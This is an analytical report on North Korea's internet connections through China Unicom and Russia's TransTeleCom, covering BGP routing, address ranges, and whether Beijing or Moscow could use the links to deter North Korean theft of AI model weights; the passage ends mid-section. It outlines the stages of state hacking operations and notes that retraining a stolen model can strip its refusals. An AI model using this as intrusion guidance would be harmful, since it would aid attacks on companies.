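# North Korea's internet links through China Unicom and Russia's TransTeleCom as leverage against AI theft

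## North Korea's internet, its hackers and what is meant by leverage

North Korea reaches the global internet mainly through China Unicom and, since October 2017, Russia's TransTeleCom. The Chinese and Russian states control these carriers, so Beijing and Moscow can each, in principle, monitor, filter or shut off a connection that the North Korean government uses every day. North Korea also runs a large hacking programme, which has stolen billions of dollars in cryptocurrency along with military secrets. As AI models have grown more valuable, people have begun to worry that the same hackers might steal a copy of a leading model from the company that trained it. Whether China and Russia could use their control of these links to stop such a theft depends on how the connection works, who uses it, and what a carrier gains by controlling it.

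### Who is online

Most North Koreans never use either link. They use an intranet called Kwangmyong ("bright light"), a network of domestic websites and services with no connection to the outside world. As of 2016, its computers had addresses from a block that networks everywhere reserve for internal use, so computers abroad cannot send anything to them. 38 North's *Beyond Pyongyang* (2026) describes a service that people reach from smartphones over the mobile network and from PCs over a national data network. It carries university courses for distance learners. The same phones offer electronic payment and, in the larger cities, shopping apps, but they cannot call abroad. Baek's *Digital Architecture of Control* (2025) gives an estimate of about 7 million people who own a North Korean smartphone.

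Only a small minority of North Koreans can use the global internet. 38 North reports that some universities and organisations in Pyongyang have access, under heavy monitoring. The security company Recorded Future studied North Korean traffic in 2017 for *North Korea's Ruling Elite Are Not Isolated* and attributed it to the few leaders and members of the elite whom the state allows online. Estimates of how many people have access are unreliable. DataReportal's *Digital 2026* puts the number who can open foreign websites at fewer than 100,000, a limit a hundred times higher than the 1,000 given in *Digital 2022*. Even the higher figure is less than half a percent of the population of about 26 million.

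Few ordinary North Koreans have access to the global internet, so an outage would mainly affect officials, state bodies and hacking units, including the people who make the decisions. But the country's phones, payments and online courses run on its intranet and would keep working. As a result, an outage would hurt North Korea far less than it would almost any other state.

### A packet from Pyongyang, and the reply

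Suppose an official in Pyongyang opens the website of a newspaper in London. The official's computer splits the request into packets, small blocks of data that each carry a source and a destination address. These addresses, called IP addresses, are 32-bit numbers, usually written as four numbers between 0 and 255.

An *address range* is a block of consecutive addresses, written as the first address followed by a slash and the number of leading bits they all share. A "/24" fixes 24 of the 32 bits and leaves eight free, which gives 2⁸ = 256 addresses; a "/22" leaves ten free and gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024. North Korea's own range is 175.45.176.0/22, which runs from 175.45.176.0 to 175.45.179.255. In August 2015, Aben found only these 1,024 addresses under the country's name (*The Internet in North Korea*), very few for a whole state. North Korea has also had other ranges available. Recorded Future lists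 210.52.109.0/24, which the Chinese carrier China Netcom (since merged into China Unicom) assigned to North Korea's posts and telecommunications company, and 77.94.35.0/24, which came from a Russian satellite company.

The packet goes first to Star Joint Venture (Star JV), the country's only internet provider, which the North Korean posts ministry set up with the Thai company Loxley Pacific. Star JV's network is an *autonomous system*, a network run by one operator and identified by a number, in this case AS131279. The internet is made up of tens of thousands of these systems connected to each other. Star JV has no line to London, so it hands the packet to an *upstream provider* (or transit provider), a carrier that connects a smaller network to the rest of the internet. In 2015 Aben found only one upstream provider for Star JV, China Unicom (AS4837). From there the packet passes from system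 to system until it reaches the newspaper's server.

Now the server has to answer, and its reply carries a North Korean address as the destination. A router in London knows which way to send it because of the *Border Gateway Protocol* (BGP), the system by which networks tell each other which address ranges they can reach. It works in steps:

- Star JV sends China Unicom a *route announcement*, a BGP message to the effect that traffic for, say, 175.45.176.0/24 can come through AS131279.
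- China Unicom passes the message to its own neighbours with its number in front, so that they learn the path "4837, 131279".
- Each neighbour adds its number and passes the message on, until routers around the world hold an entry for the range and a chain of networks that leads to it.

The London router sends the reply to the next network on that chain, and so on back to Pyongyang.

If China Unicom withdraws the announcement, the entries disappear from the world's routers, usually within minutes, and replies stop arriving by that path. Packets from Pyongyang may still get out, but they are of little use without replies, because an ordinary web connection starts only after each side has answered the other. If a second upstream provider has announced the same range, routers switch to the path through that provider. A carrier can also block traffic more simply, without using BGP, by dropping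 packets to or from chosen addresses or turning off the port where the customer's cable plugs in.

Outsiders can follow much of this because many networks publish the BGP messages they receive. BGP data show that Star JV connects to China Unicom, but not how many cables join them or how much traffic the cables can carry. A missing announcement also does not always mean that the connection is down. During an outage on 10 August 2015, when North Korea's address ranges had vanished from BGP, Aben found that between 20% and 35% of test queries to the country's name servers (the computers that match names ending in .kp to addresses) still seemed to get an answer. Some networks may have kept a route without passing it on, or the answers may have come from fake servers. Aben could not determine which.

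### The hackers and what they take

Most of North Korea's hacking skill sits in the Reconnaissance General Bureau (RGB), its main foreign intelligence agency, according to *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of eleven states that tracks breaches of UN sanctions. The report counts at least seven separate hacking groups within the bureau. Four belong to its 110 Research Institute and work largely on raising money. Another, Andariel, targets defence, aerospace, nuclear and engineering organisations for technical secrets. The agency seems to have grown. In September 2025 a North Korean statement first called it the General Reconnaissance Information Bureau, though the older name is still more familiar. South Korea's unification ministry took the new name as a sign of expansion, according to The Korea Times' *N.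 Korea presumed to expand spy agency by bolstering intelligence capability* (2025). In July 2026 the ruling party's military commission called for broadly widening the agency's functions again, as Times of Suriname's *North Korea vows boost to nuclear buildup, military intelligence* reported. The leadership keeps reorganising the units beneath the agency, so charts of them date quickly. Sekoia and Kudelski Security's *Beyond Lazarus* interprets the reshuffling as a deliberate way to keep agencies competing for Kim Jong Un's favour, which also makes it harder for foreign governments to attribute an attack to a particular office.

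North Korea also has thousands of IT workers who take remote programming jobs with foreign companies under false identities and send their pay home. MSMT found delegations of them in at least eight countries, with 1,000 to 1,500 people in China alone. Some use their access as employees to break in further, and 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) treats this overlap with the hackers as a key lesson of the MSMT's work. Where the workers are matters for the question of the links, because a programmer in Shenyang goes online through a Chinese connection like any other resident and doesn't need to use Star JV's network. Some of the activity does come from North Korea's own addresses, though. MSMT ties devices of the RGB's 722 Liaison Office, which mixes freelance programming with hacking, to nine addresses inside 175.45.178.0/24, and found an overlap with activity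 in the range from China Netcom.

North Korea's best-documented thefts are of cryptocurrency. MSMT attributes thefts of at least $1.19 billion to North Korea in 2024 and at least $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025, most of it from a single theft from the exchange Bybit. The US State Department later put the 2025 total above $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). The theft from the exchange Binance in October 2026, which Reddy (2026) covers in *FBI confirms North Korea behind record $6.36B Binance crypto heist*, was about three times as large as the 2025 total. North Korea's hackers also regularly steal technical knowledge from defence companies, often for use in missile and nuclear work. Model weights do not appear in the executive summary of the MSMT's report, but they would suit hackers who already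 specialise in breaking into companies and stealing files.

### Why a copy of the weights is enough

*Model weights* are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. They start out close to random. During training, software running on thousands of specialised chips repeatedly feeds the model examples, measures how far its output is from the right one, and adjusts each number slightly to reduce the error. To run the finished model, a computer turns the user's text into numbers, multiplies and adds these with the weights through many layers, and calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text. Running it requires neither the training data nor the machines used for training.

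Anyone who copies the weights can therefore run the model, given enough hardware and a description of how the layers fit together, which takes up very little space compared with the weights. People already run models this way when companies publish the weights. A thief avoids the cost of training and also escapes the developer's controls. The company cannot close the account of someone who runs the model on a private machine, and further training can remove much of the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

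When hackers steal cryptocurrency, the coins leave the victim's wallet, their movements stay visible on a public ledger, and an exchange that spots them can sometimes freeze them. A thief who steals a model's weights copies them and leaves the originals in place, so the victim may notice nothing, and nobody can freeze the copy or be sure of having deleted the last one. A carrier that acts an hour after the copying has finished is too late to prevent the theft. However, the largest models need a great many scarce chips to run at any scale, and the thief gets only the model as it stood that day, without the staff or equipment to build its successor.

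### Denial, bargaining leverage and monitoring

People may mean quite different things by China's or Russia's "leverage" over North Korea's internet. Suppose North Korean hackers have broken into an AI company's network and are about to copy its model weights.

*Denial* is leverage that works by making an act impossible or harder. If the hackers are in Pyongyang and can send commands out only through China Unicom, the company can stop the theft by cutting the line. It could also block some addresses or slow large transfers while leaving other traffic alone. Cutting or filtering North Korea's link would not affect a team working from abroad, such as from an apartment in Shenyang, China.

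*Bargaining leverage* works by threatening a loss unless behaviour changes, and the hackers' location matters much less here. Beijing could warn Pyongyang that its officials will lose their connection if anyone under its command, anywhere, steals from an AI company. For the warning to work, North Korea's leaders must value the connection more than what they expect to gain from the theft. They must also believe that China would carry out the threat, and that it would hold off if they complied. Once the carrier cuts the line, it can no longer threaten to do so and can only offer to restore it.

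*Monitoring* means using control of a link to observe traffic instead of stopping it. Even when encryption hides a packet's contents, the carrier can record its addresses, its size and the time it passed. These records could expose a theft in progress or help prove afterwards who was behind it. Monitoring works only while the link stays open and the hackers keep using it, so a government that cuts the link can no longer learn from it. A Chinese or Russian company initially holds the records, and an American AI developer benefits only if that company or its government chooses to share them.

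The usefulness of the links in a given case depends on three tests. **The first is whether the activity needs the link.** Denial and monitoring work only if some part of the theft itself crosses the link. For bargaining leverage, the North Korean state only has to need the link for something it cares about, such as banking, propaganda or the leadership's own browsing.

**Can the link be replaced?** Two upstream providers are few by international standards, and *North Korea*, the Internet Society's profile of the country's network, rates the diversity of its connections as poor. But either provider can replace the other if it has room for the extra traffic. Star JV has also had backup satellite links in the past, as Aben notes, and hackers can move abroad. A connection too slow for a ministry may still be good enough for a break-in, because a hacker typing commands to a distant computer uses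 very little capacity.

**Does the link's owner want to act?** A state may have leverage that would work and choose not to use it, because it values its relations with Pyongyang, gains from the hacking, or does not see AI theft from American companies as its problem. This test is the hardest to apply from outside, since a government that cannot stop a theft and one that does not care to will both appear to do nothing. Inaction alone is therefore weak evidence about either power or motive. The two links have different owners, so China and Russia have to be assessed separately, and North Korea stays online if only one of them cuts its line.

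## How China Unicom and TransTeleCom carry North Korea's traffic

North Korea had limited internet access before it used either of its present carriers. Government-approved users first connected by dial-up over telephone lines to China, according to *Telecommunications in North Korea*, an encyclopaedia article, and in 2003 the Berlin businessman Jan Holtermann formed a joint venture with the government called KCC Europe. His connection ran by satellite. KCC Europe also operated the country's internet domain, .kp, and let it go offline for several months, according to the Benton Institute's *North Korea's Internet domain is in new hands*. Star JV took over the domain in practice in December 2010 and formally in May 2011.

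By then Star JV had its fibre link through China Unicom, which opened in 2010 and carried nearly all traffic to North Korea's own addresses for the next seven years. The one exception was a backup route through the satellite operator Intelsat, which appeared in BGP data on 5 April 2012. North Korea Tech's *DPRK gets second link to Internet* found that this route served 175.45.176.0/24, one of Star JV's four ranges. According to most accounts, it ended within about a year. The Register's *Russian telco backs up North Korea's sole Internet link* (2017) cites a finding by the security company Cloudmark that Star JV was still reachable through Intelsat in 2015, but Aben's routing data from that August showed only China Unicom.

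### The line along the Russian railway

The second fibre link appeared at 09:07:51 UTC on 1 October 2017, when networks abroad began to receive routing announcements with TransTeleCom (AS20485) as a path to Star JV. This is according to CircleID's *Russia Appears to Have Begun Providing an Internet Connection to North Korea*, which quotes Doug Madory, then an analyst at the network research firm Dyn.

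TransTeleCom is a subsidiary of the state-owned Russian Railways and lays its fibre alongside the tracks. Its own map shows a line from Vladivostok to the North Korean border, according to 38 North's *Russia Provides New Internet Connection to North Korea*. The cable then presumably crosses the Friendship Bridge, a railway bridge over the Tumen River between Khasan in Russia and Tumangang in North Korea. Nobody outside the two countries seems to have published direct evidence of this, but the cable has few other places to cross. Tearline's *Making Solid Tracks*, a survey of North Korea's railway connections, lists the bridge as the only rail crossing to Russia, compared with several to China.

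An older plan fits the same route. A 2008 US diplomatic cable, published by the New Zealand news site Scoop, relayed a Russian news agency's report that TransTeleCom and North Korea's communications ministry would lay fibre along the 54 kilometres of railway from Khasan to the port of Najin. Builders have since been working on a road bridge at the same border crossing, and Bermudez, Cha and Jun followed their progress in satellite images during 2025. The bridge could eventually carry another fibre cable, but a second cable so close to the first would add little protection against a local accident or a Russian decision to cut both.

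Inside North Korea, the traffic has to cross most of the country to reach Pyongyang. It may use the national fibre backbone, which 38 North traces to a project with the United Nations Development Programme in the early 1990s. Routing data don't cover this stretch or show where China Unicom's cable crosses the border.

TransTeleCom neither confirmed nor denied the new service. RFE/RL reported that the company told reporters it "historically had a junction of trunk networks with North Korea" under a 2009 agreement with Korea Posts and Telecommunications Corporation. The Diplomat's *North Korea Adds New Russian Internet Link* (2017) therefore suggested that the link was probably not entirely new and that the change was in its capacity. The two telephone networks may have been connected by cable for years, even though BGP data from before October 2017 show no Russian path to Star JV.

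The 2017 crisis can at most explain why North Korea and TransTeleCom put their 2009 agreement to use when they did. The link went live a day after the reported end of a US Cyber Command operation against North Korean hackers, while Chinese companies were under pressure to stop doing business with the North. The whole country could go offline if its single Chinese link failed, so Martyn Williams, in North Korea Tech's *North Korea gets a new Internet link from Russia*, read the new link as a reaction to both events. That is a reasonable explanation of the date.

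### Which carrier serves which addresses

Announcing a route through a carrier does not prove that traffic takes it, and in the first days traffic mostly did not go through TransTeleCom. TransTeleCom first announced three of Star JV's four ranges. After an hour these routes disappeared, which made all four ranges unstable. The routes then returned, but TransTeleCom soon stopped carrying two of them. The French network engineer Bortzmeyer (2017), in *Deuxième lien Internet pour la Corée du Nord, ça se voit où ?*, traced where the packets went. On 3 October he had three measuring devices inside TransTeleCom's network send test packets to an address in 175.45.176.0/24. The packets left Moscow, passed through the American carriers Level 3 and Verizon, and arrived at China Unicom. A day later a test to 175.45.178.1 went straight from TransTeleCom to Star JV, with a reply in about 130 milliseconds.

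The division has changed at least once since then. Recorded Future's *North Korea's Ruling Elite Adapt Internet Behavior to Foreign Scrutiny* (2018) found that TransTeleCom carried only 175.45.178.0/24 from December 2017 to March 2018, and the company's *Shifting Patterns in Internet Use* found the same for the months up to August. In mid-September 2019, Star JV moved a second range, 175.45.177.0/24, completely from China Unicom to TransTeleCom, according to Recorded Future's *How North Korea Revolutionized the Internet as a Tool for Rogue Regimes* (2020). This was the only range that TransTeleCom had not announced in October 2017. The split was still visible in March 2025, when Madory, by then at the network monitoring company Kentik, traced routes to two of the ranges. *North Korea Downed by Faulty ROA* reported that one was reachable only through China and the other only through Russia.

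| Range | 1 October 2017 | December 2017 to August 2018 | After mid-September 2019 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 175.45.176.0/24 | China Unicom; announced for a time through TransTeleCom too | China Unicom | China Unicom | China Unicom only, by way of Cenbong |
| 175.45.177.0/24 | China Unicom | China Unicom | TransTeleCom | TransTeleCom only |
| 175.45.178.0/24 | Moves to TransTeleCom | TransTeleCom | TransTeleCom | Not covered |
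| 175.45.179.0/24 | China Unicom; announced for a time through TransTeleCom too | China Unicom | China Unicom | Not covered |

On the Chinese side, Star JV now passes the route for 175.45.176.0/24 to Cenbong Int'l Holdings (AS134544), which passes it to China Unicom. IPinfo's *AS134544*, an entry in a commercial database of networks, places Cenbong in Hong Kong and lists Star JV as the only network downstream of it. In October 2017 the path that Bortzmeyer looked up still ran directly from China Unicom to Star JV, so Cenbong must have been added later, though the reason isn't clear. Cenbong's Hong Kong registration doesn't show that packets pass through Hong Kong, since BGP paths list companies and not places.

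IPinfo lists a second upstream provider for Cenbong, HKBN Enterprise Solutions, which is also in Hong Kong. In March 2025, none of the paths to 175.45.176.0/24 that Madory examined went through HKBN. But if only China Unicom dropped the route, Cenbong could in principle offer it to HKBN instead, and Beijing would need to stop both Hong Kong companies as well as its own state carrier. Beijing could probably do this easily, but a decision by China Unicom alone might not be enough to cut the route.

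Two smaller ranges are outside Star JV's 1,024 addresses. The first, 210.52.109.0/24, comes from China Netcom. Recorded Future found in 2018 that it reached the internet through a different Chinese autonomous system, AS9929, so withdrawing Star JV's routes would not by itself take it offline. About half the time, the path also included an autonomous system number belonging to the American carrier Sprint, but the researchers could not tell whether the traffic passed through equipment in the United States. North Korea may borrow other ranges too. During an outage on 20 August 2015, Aben saw the China Netcom range and another Chinese range drop out in much the same pattern as North Korea's own, but neither did in the outage ten days earlier.

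The difference in ownership matters if the carriers fall out with Pyongyang. The registration record that Bortzmeyer looked up marks Star JV's addresses as "portable", which means they come directly from APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, and Star JV can take them to any carrier willing to announce them. The Chinese range comes from a Chinese carrier's own allocation, and that carrier can take it back.

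The second small range, 77.94.35.0/24, is the satellite range, which Recorded Future traced to SatGate in Lebanon in 2018 and 2019. It may no longer have North Korean users. In 2015, Aben already thought that one registration linking satellite addresses to North Korean customers looked out of date.

Other addresses labelled "North Korea" are often not in the country. Trend Micro's *A Closer Look at North Korea's Internet* found that some virtual private network companies, which relay customers' traffic through other computers, had labelled servers in the Czech Republic, Luxembourg and the United States as North Korean, apparently as a marketing trick. Blocking or monitoring traffic by country label would therefore affect some machines outside North Korea.

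### How much goes through Russia

Three figures circulate for Russia's share, and they measure different things. The first, around 60%, dates from the link's opening days. Business Insider's *A state-sponsored Russian company is providing internet for North Korea*, citing Reuters, gave it as a share of traffic. Wapack Labs (2017), a security company, gave it as the "route allocation" of traffic. A third version gave it as a share of capacity, which Bortzmeyer dismissed as probably pure speculation, since routes do not reveal capacity.

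The 60% figure does not match the share of ranges either. TransTeleCom first announced three out of four, or 75%, and within days carried one out of four, or 25%. The figure may come from counting how many foreign networks preferred the Russian path while both carriers were announcing the same ranges. That count would reflect routing abroad rather than how much traffic North Koreans were sending. The 60% is not a reliable estimate of traffic.

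The later figures have a clearer basis. Recorded Future collected data on internet activity to and from North Korean addresses, sorted it by address range, and looked up which carrier served each range. It found that TransTeleCom carried about 36% in early 2018, when it served one range, and 45% in late 2019, after a second had moved to it. These are shares of the activity Recorded Future could observe through third-party data, which may not be representative of all traffic. They also depend on where Star JV puts its busiest machines. Two addresses in 175.45.176.0/24 handled an average of about 30% of all North Korean traffic over almost three years, so moving a couple of servers could substantially shift the national split between China and Russia without any change in the links.

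North Korea's traffic through China grew even as Russia's share rose. Recorded Future estimated that total volume grew by nearly 300% between early 2017 and late 2019, to almost four times its original level. At the start, China Unicom carried all of it. If 55% of the larger total still went through China Unicom in 2019, the company was carrying about twice as much as before the Russian link opened, even though Russia took much of the growth.

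No comparable figure exists for the years since. The March 2025 routes show that both carriers were in use, but not how much traffic each one carried.

### Why the second link is not automatic backup

If one of the two carriers fails, the other takes over automatically only when both are already announcing the same address range. Star JV did not have this arrangement for the two ranges that Madory examined in 2025. If China Unicom had withdrawn 175.45.176.0/24, the world's routers would have had no path to it through Russia, even though the Russian line was working.

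To rescue the range, Star JV would have to move it:

1. Star JV sends TransTeleCom a route announcement for 175.45.176.0/24. Either an engineer changes the router's settings, or the router already has a rule to do this when the Chinese link fails.
2. TransTeleCom has to accept it. Carriers usually keep a list of the ranges each customer may announce and discard the rest, so that a customer's mistake doesn't spread. TransTeleCom did announce this range in October 2017, so it may still be on the list. If not, someone in Russia has to add it.
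3. TransTeleCom passes the announcement to its neighbours. Many of them check it against security records that state which network may announce a range. Star JV has had valid records for all four ranges since March 2025. They name Star JV itself and not its carrier, so a change of carrier does not invalidate them.
4. Routers around the world add the new path, and replies start to arrive over the Russian line, provided it has room for them.

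The last step takes minutes. The human steps could take from a few minutes to days, depending on whether the two companies have agreed on the switch beforehand and whether Moscow wants to help. Star JV may be slow, since it took more than 16 hours to correct a simple error in its own security records during the March 2025 outage. But it moved a range between carriers in September 2019, and it could easily make future switches automatic. It could announce every range through both carriers all the time, or add a single announcement for the whole 175.45.176.0/22 block through each. Routers follow the most specific entry they have, so they would use the larger block only if a smaller range inside it disappeared. It is harder to tell whether Star JV has a rule that switches carriers only after a failure, because outsiders cannot see such a rule until it takes effect.

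People in Pyongyang who only make outgoing connections could get around a Chinese cutoff more quickly. Many computers can share one public address, with a router tracking which reply belongs to which machine. In 2018 Recorded Future found that Star JV spread outgoing traffic over at least eight addresses in 175.45.176.0/24. If China cut that range off, Star JV could move the same users to addresses in a range that Russia already serves, without either carrier's permission. Websites and mail servers are harder to move because the rest of the world has to learn their new addresses. A Chinese cutoff would therefore probably do more lasting damage to North Korea's propaganda sites than to a hacker, who needs only a working outgoing connection.

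Losing one link can also affect websites reached through the other. Computers abroad cannot find a .kp website without the country's name servers, and in 2015 the only two that answered were both in 175.45.176.0/24. In June 2019 North Korean administrators moved them to 175.45.177.0/24, and three months later that range moved to TransTeleCom. Most of the country's public websites stayed in the range that China Unicom serves. If that is still so, losing the Russian link would make those sites hard to find from abroad even if the Chinese link still worked.

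Losing the Russian routes may already have taken North Korean services offline. NK News reported that after Russian routes were lost, the sites of the foreign ministry and state news agency and the country's email services went down within minutes of each other for 10 to 15 minutes, and two other sites for up to 25. The Chinese routes stayed up throughout, according to NK Pro's *North Korea could cut itself off from global internet*. The misplaced name servers would explain the outages, but so would a power cut in Pyongyang, which the security researcher Junade Ali thought more likely.

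Both links also end at Star JV, so neither helps if the fault is there. Deccan Herald's *North Korea internet hit by a major outage, analyst says* (2025) reported that Ali saw every route fail in June 2025, whether through China or Russia. A problem inside North Korea explains this more simply than two foreign carriers acting at the same moment.

### Room on the lines, and ways around them

Neither carrier appears to have published its line's capacity, so it is unknown whether either line could carry all of North Korea's traffic. China Unicom carried the traffic alone until 2017, but total traffic grew about fourfold over the next two years. Complaints about speed are weak evidence of capacity. The country's websites were notoriously slow in 2018, but Recorded Future blamed overloaded shared servers as well as limited bandwidth, much of which was used for video and online games.

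North Korea's demand is modest, though. The same study compared the number of computers behind the country's addresses to that of a medium-sized company. Modern fibre can carry far more traffic than such a company needs, so the likely limits are the equipment at each end and the amount of service Star JV pays for. A carrier can raise both without laying a new cable. If China cut its link and Moscow wanted to replace it, limited capacity would probably delay Russia but not prevent it from doing so. The same holds for China if Russia cut its link, since China has carried all the traffic before.

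There are also hints of a third path. In the days after the loss of Russian routes, an expert told NK Pro that routes into North Korea now led to the Philippines, and that the country might be preparing to go "fully dark". The new routes don't imply a shutdown, because a government that wants to leave the internet can withdraw its route announcements without first sending them elsewhere. The Philippine routing could be a new carrier, a temporary detour or an error in the databases that match network equipment to countries, and the report alone isn't enough to tell which. According to AsiaOne's *North Korean internet was hit by DDoS cyberattack, network monitoring firm says* (2026), Kentik found that waves of traffic from several countries, including the Philippines, began at the same time during the disruption of October 2026, and Madory identified them as a deliberate flood intended to overwhelm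 the network. That disruption therefore doesn't point to a change of carrier either.

Satellite links are the more realistic alternative to the two cables. Trend Micro noted that several satellite operators cover North Korea, but could not establish who in the country may use them. NK Insider's *Communication Technologies for Engaging Citizens in North Korea* (2026) gives a pessimistic assessment of satellites as a way for outsiders to reach ordinary North Koreans. It describes the Thuraya network as highly vulnerable to interception. It also says Starlink cannot yet be used inside the country on any meaningful scale, whereas smugglers have reportedly brought at least 50,000 terminals into Iran.

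Unlike a citizen with a smuggled satellite terminal, a state hacking unit does not have to hide from North Korea's own police. It would mainly need an operator willing to serve it, or an account in somebody else's name. Traditional satellites like Intelsat's orbit so high that a command and its reply take at least half a second, which is tiresome but workable for a hacker. If the operator is neither Chinese nor Russian, it and its own government have the power to cut the connection, and Beijing and Moscow would have to ask them to do it.

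## How far North Korean hacking depends on the two links

Whether a hacking operation needs either link depends mainly on where the hackers are. Hackers in North Korea have to use one of the links unless they have a satellite connection, while those abroad can use a local line. North Korea has used both arrangements, but the evidence is too patchy to estimate reliably how much hacking is done each way.

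### What each stage sends over the network

A typical theft starts with research on the target. In the US case against the North Korean programmer Park Jin Hyok, FBI agent Shields's *Criminal Complaint* (2018) describes hackers who read about companies and individual employees, used services that find a company's email addresses, and signed up for business directories. To a carrier, this looks like ordinary browsing. People anywhere can do this research and pass on what they find.

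The hackers then contact someone at the company under a false name, by email or through a job site. The email provider or job site delivers the message to the victim, so only the sender's connection to that service could cross a North Korean link.

The intrusion begins when the victim runs a program that contains malware. The malware contacts a computer that the hackers control, often one they have rented or hijacked in a third country, and collects instructions from it. If the operator is in Pyongyang, the commands sent to that computer and the results sent back cross one of the two links, but the traffic between that computer and the victim does not.

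To steal cryptocurrency, hackers get the victim's own system to approve a transfer, and the computers that maintain the coin's public ledger then record it. Nothing of value has to travel to North Korea. Stolen files do have to be sent somewhere, and the first stop is often a *staging server*, a rented or hijacked computer in a third country where the hackers store the data until they want it.

The last stage is reporting home. Operators abroad receive orders from Pyongyang and have to account for their work, so this is the only stage that always requires communication with North Korea. But they may not need the two links for it. They can send a report through an embassy or by courier, and a short encrypted message can get through on a very poor connection.

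Hackers also hide their location by passing traffic through relays. If an operator in Pyongyang works through a relay in Germany, the victim's records show a German address, even though the traffic crossed the Chinese or Russian line to reach the relay. A company that finds no North Korean addresses in its records therefore can't conclude that the links played no part. The carrier can see the connection from Pyongyang to the relay, but not which company the operator is attacking.

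### The Sony attack and the case against Park

The best public evidence that hackers used North Korea's own IP addresses comes from American investigations. In November 2014 a group calling itself Guardians of Peace attacked Sony Pictures Entertainment, which was about to release a comedy about Kim Jong Un. The hackers stole films and confidential information and then disabled thousands of computers.

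In a January 2015 speech at Fordham University, James Comey, then director of the FBI, said the hackers who attacked Sony had sometimes sent the company threatening emails from an internet address that only North Korea used (Los Angeles Times, *FBI head details evidence that North Korea was behind Sony hack*, 2015). They usually worked through relays but connected directly several times, "either because they forgot or because of a technical problem", in Comey's words (Dark Reading, *FBI Director Says Sloppy North Korean Hackers Gave Themselves Away*). When they noticed, they quickly disconnected.

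Fordham University's account of the speech also ties the exposed addresses to emails sent to Sony employees, so Comey's remarks are evidence about the threats, not about how the films left Sony's network. Comey said doubters did not have the facts the FBI had, so at that point outsiders had to take the addresses on trust.

Dark Reading raised the possibility that the North Korean computers were themselves relays for someone elsewhere. That would matter a great deal for assigning blame, but much less for whether the operation used the link. If a hacker abroad had routed the emails through a computer in Pyongyang, the traffic would have crossed the link on the way in and again on the way out. In late 2014 it would almost certainly have gone through China Unicom, because the Russian link did not yet exist.

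The 2018 complaint against Park goes much further. Shields drew on about 100 search warrants for roughly 1,000 email and social media accounts, and about 85 formal requests to foreign countries for evidence. He alleged that the same group had attacked Sony, stolen $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016 and written WannaCry, malware that encrypted files on computers around the world in May 2017 and demanded payment.

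From early 2014 to the end of 2015, Shields traced the group's malicious activity to four addresses within Star JV's 1,024. In late March 2016 it moved to four others. The last number of each address had risen by the same amount, as if someone had renumbered a whole office at once. Each address and its successor had a different pattern of use:

- The first had links to internet names that the group had built into malware for attacking banks, so that infected computers could find their controllers.
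- From the second, the group used false identities to send emails containing malware or links to it. It also scanned computers for weaknesses and broke into some of them directly.
- The third carried malicious activity too, but the hackers also used it for their personal accounts and for ordinary programming jobs.
- Some of the same people used the fourth to open accounts at Park's employer, a North Korean front company, including under their real names.

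The group also managed some of its relays from North Korea. Its Brambul worm, which spread by guessing passwords, emailed the login details of each computer it infected to accounts the hackers controlled, which let the hackers use those computers as relays. According to Shields, someone logged in to one of these accounts from a North Korean IP address in November and December 2016, and to another in 2017.

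In these records, North Korean addresses appear at the first-contact and intrusion stages of real attacks. Shields also counts a connection as "North Korean" if it started at a North Korean address and then passed through a relay. That definition works for assessing dependence on the two links because relayed traffic still has to cross the border.

The complaint has limits as evidence. It had to establish only probable cause, the standard for an arrest warrant, and it covers a period that ended in August 2017, before TransTeleCom's link opened. It also doesn't estimate how much of its work the group did from North Korea. Shields wrote that its members worked there "and in China, among other places". Park spent at least some of the time between 2011 and 2013 in Dalian, on a team of North Korean programmers with paying clients around the world, and seems to have gone home before the Sony attack.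 If the state could post a programmer to Dalian, it could probably post hackers there too. The addresses are good evidence that the group used the link, but they don't show that it had no alternative.

### A quiet line in the spring of 2017

A study of North Korea's internet traffic seems to contradict the complaint. Recorded Future examined activity to and from the country's addresses between 1 April and 6 July 2017, using data from Team Cymru, a company that collects internet traffic records. It found almost no malicious activity coming from North Korean territory and inferred that most of the state's hacking took place abroad.

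The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the investigators had different evidence. Traffic records show which computers exchanged data and when. The FBI also had the contents of email accounts. When a hacker in Pyongyang opens a Gmail account full of stolen passwords, the traffic records show only a visit to Gmail, like thousands of others. The 2017 login that Shields described could have happened during the weeks of the study without standing out.

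Hacking also accounts for little of the traffic on a line that people use mostly for entertainment. Games and streaming made up 65% of the activity, and one person watching a video can generate as much traffic as hundreds of people typing commands. Users disguised less than 1% of the activity, but a careful hacker's traffic would be in that share. Recorded Future found unusual activity there, including large transfers through chains of relays and the use of Metasploit, a toolkit for breaking into computers that security testers also use. Elsewhere in the data, the researchers saw what may have been attempts to probe an Indian remote-sensing centre, an Indian metallurgy laboratory and a Philippine research institute, but they could not confirm that any of this was malicious.

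WannaCry struck in the middle of the study period. It spread from one victim's computer to the next without further commands, so hardly any of its traffic had to cross North Korea's link, even if its creators were in Pyongyang. Traffic on the link could therefore stay low during a worldwide North Korean attack.

Recorded Future's evidence that the hackers were abroad is indirect. It found unusually heavy traffic between North Korea and India, Malaysia, New Zealand, Nepal, Kenya, Mozambique and Indonesia. Much of this traffic involved local news outlets and government sites, and India alone accounted for almost a fifth of all activity. The pattern was similar for China, where reports had already placed North Korean hackers in a hotel in Shenyang, so the researchers reasoned that the other seven countries probably hosted hackers too. But students and diplomats also read local news and contact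 local offices, and the same data suggested that North Korea had students at seven or more Indian universities.

The study covers only 14 weeks, and in a passage about missile tests the researchers wrote that they had not been able to examine levels of malicious activity. That is hard to reconcile with a firm conclusion based on the near absence of such activity. The data support the narrower claim that North Korea was not running large, noisy attacks directly from its own addresses that spring, but they can't rule out a modest number of operators in Pyongyang working quietly through relays.

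### Hackers on TransTeleCom's own addresses

Trend Micro's *Russian Infrastructure Plays Crucial Role in North Korean Cybercrime Operations* (April 2025) suggests a third possibility, in which hackers reach the internet through a Russian carrier without using Star JV's addresses. It describes a group the company calls Void Dokkaebi, which poses as a recruiter, invites software developers to job interviews and gets them to run malware as part of a test. The group mainly aims to steal cryptocurrency. One of its fake employers, BlockNovas, had a professional website, LinkedIn staff profiles and a South Carolina street address that was an empty lot.

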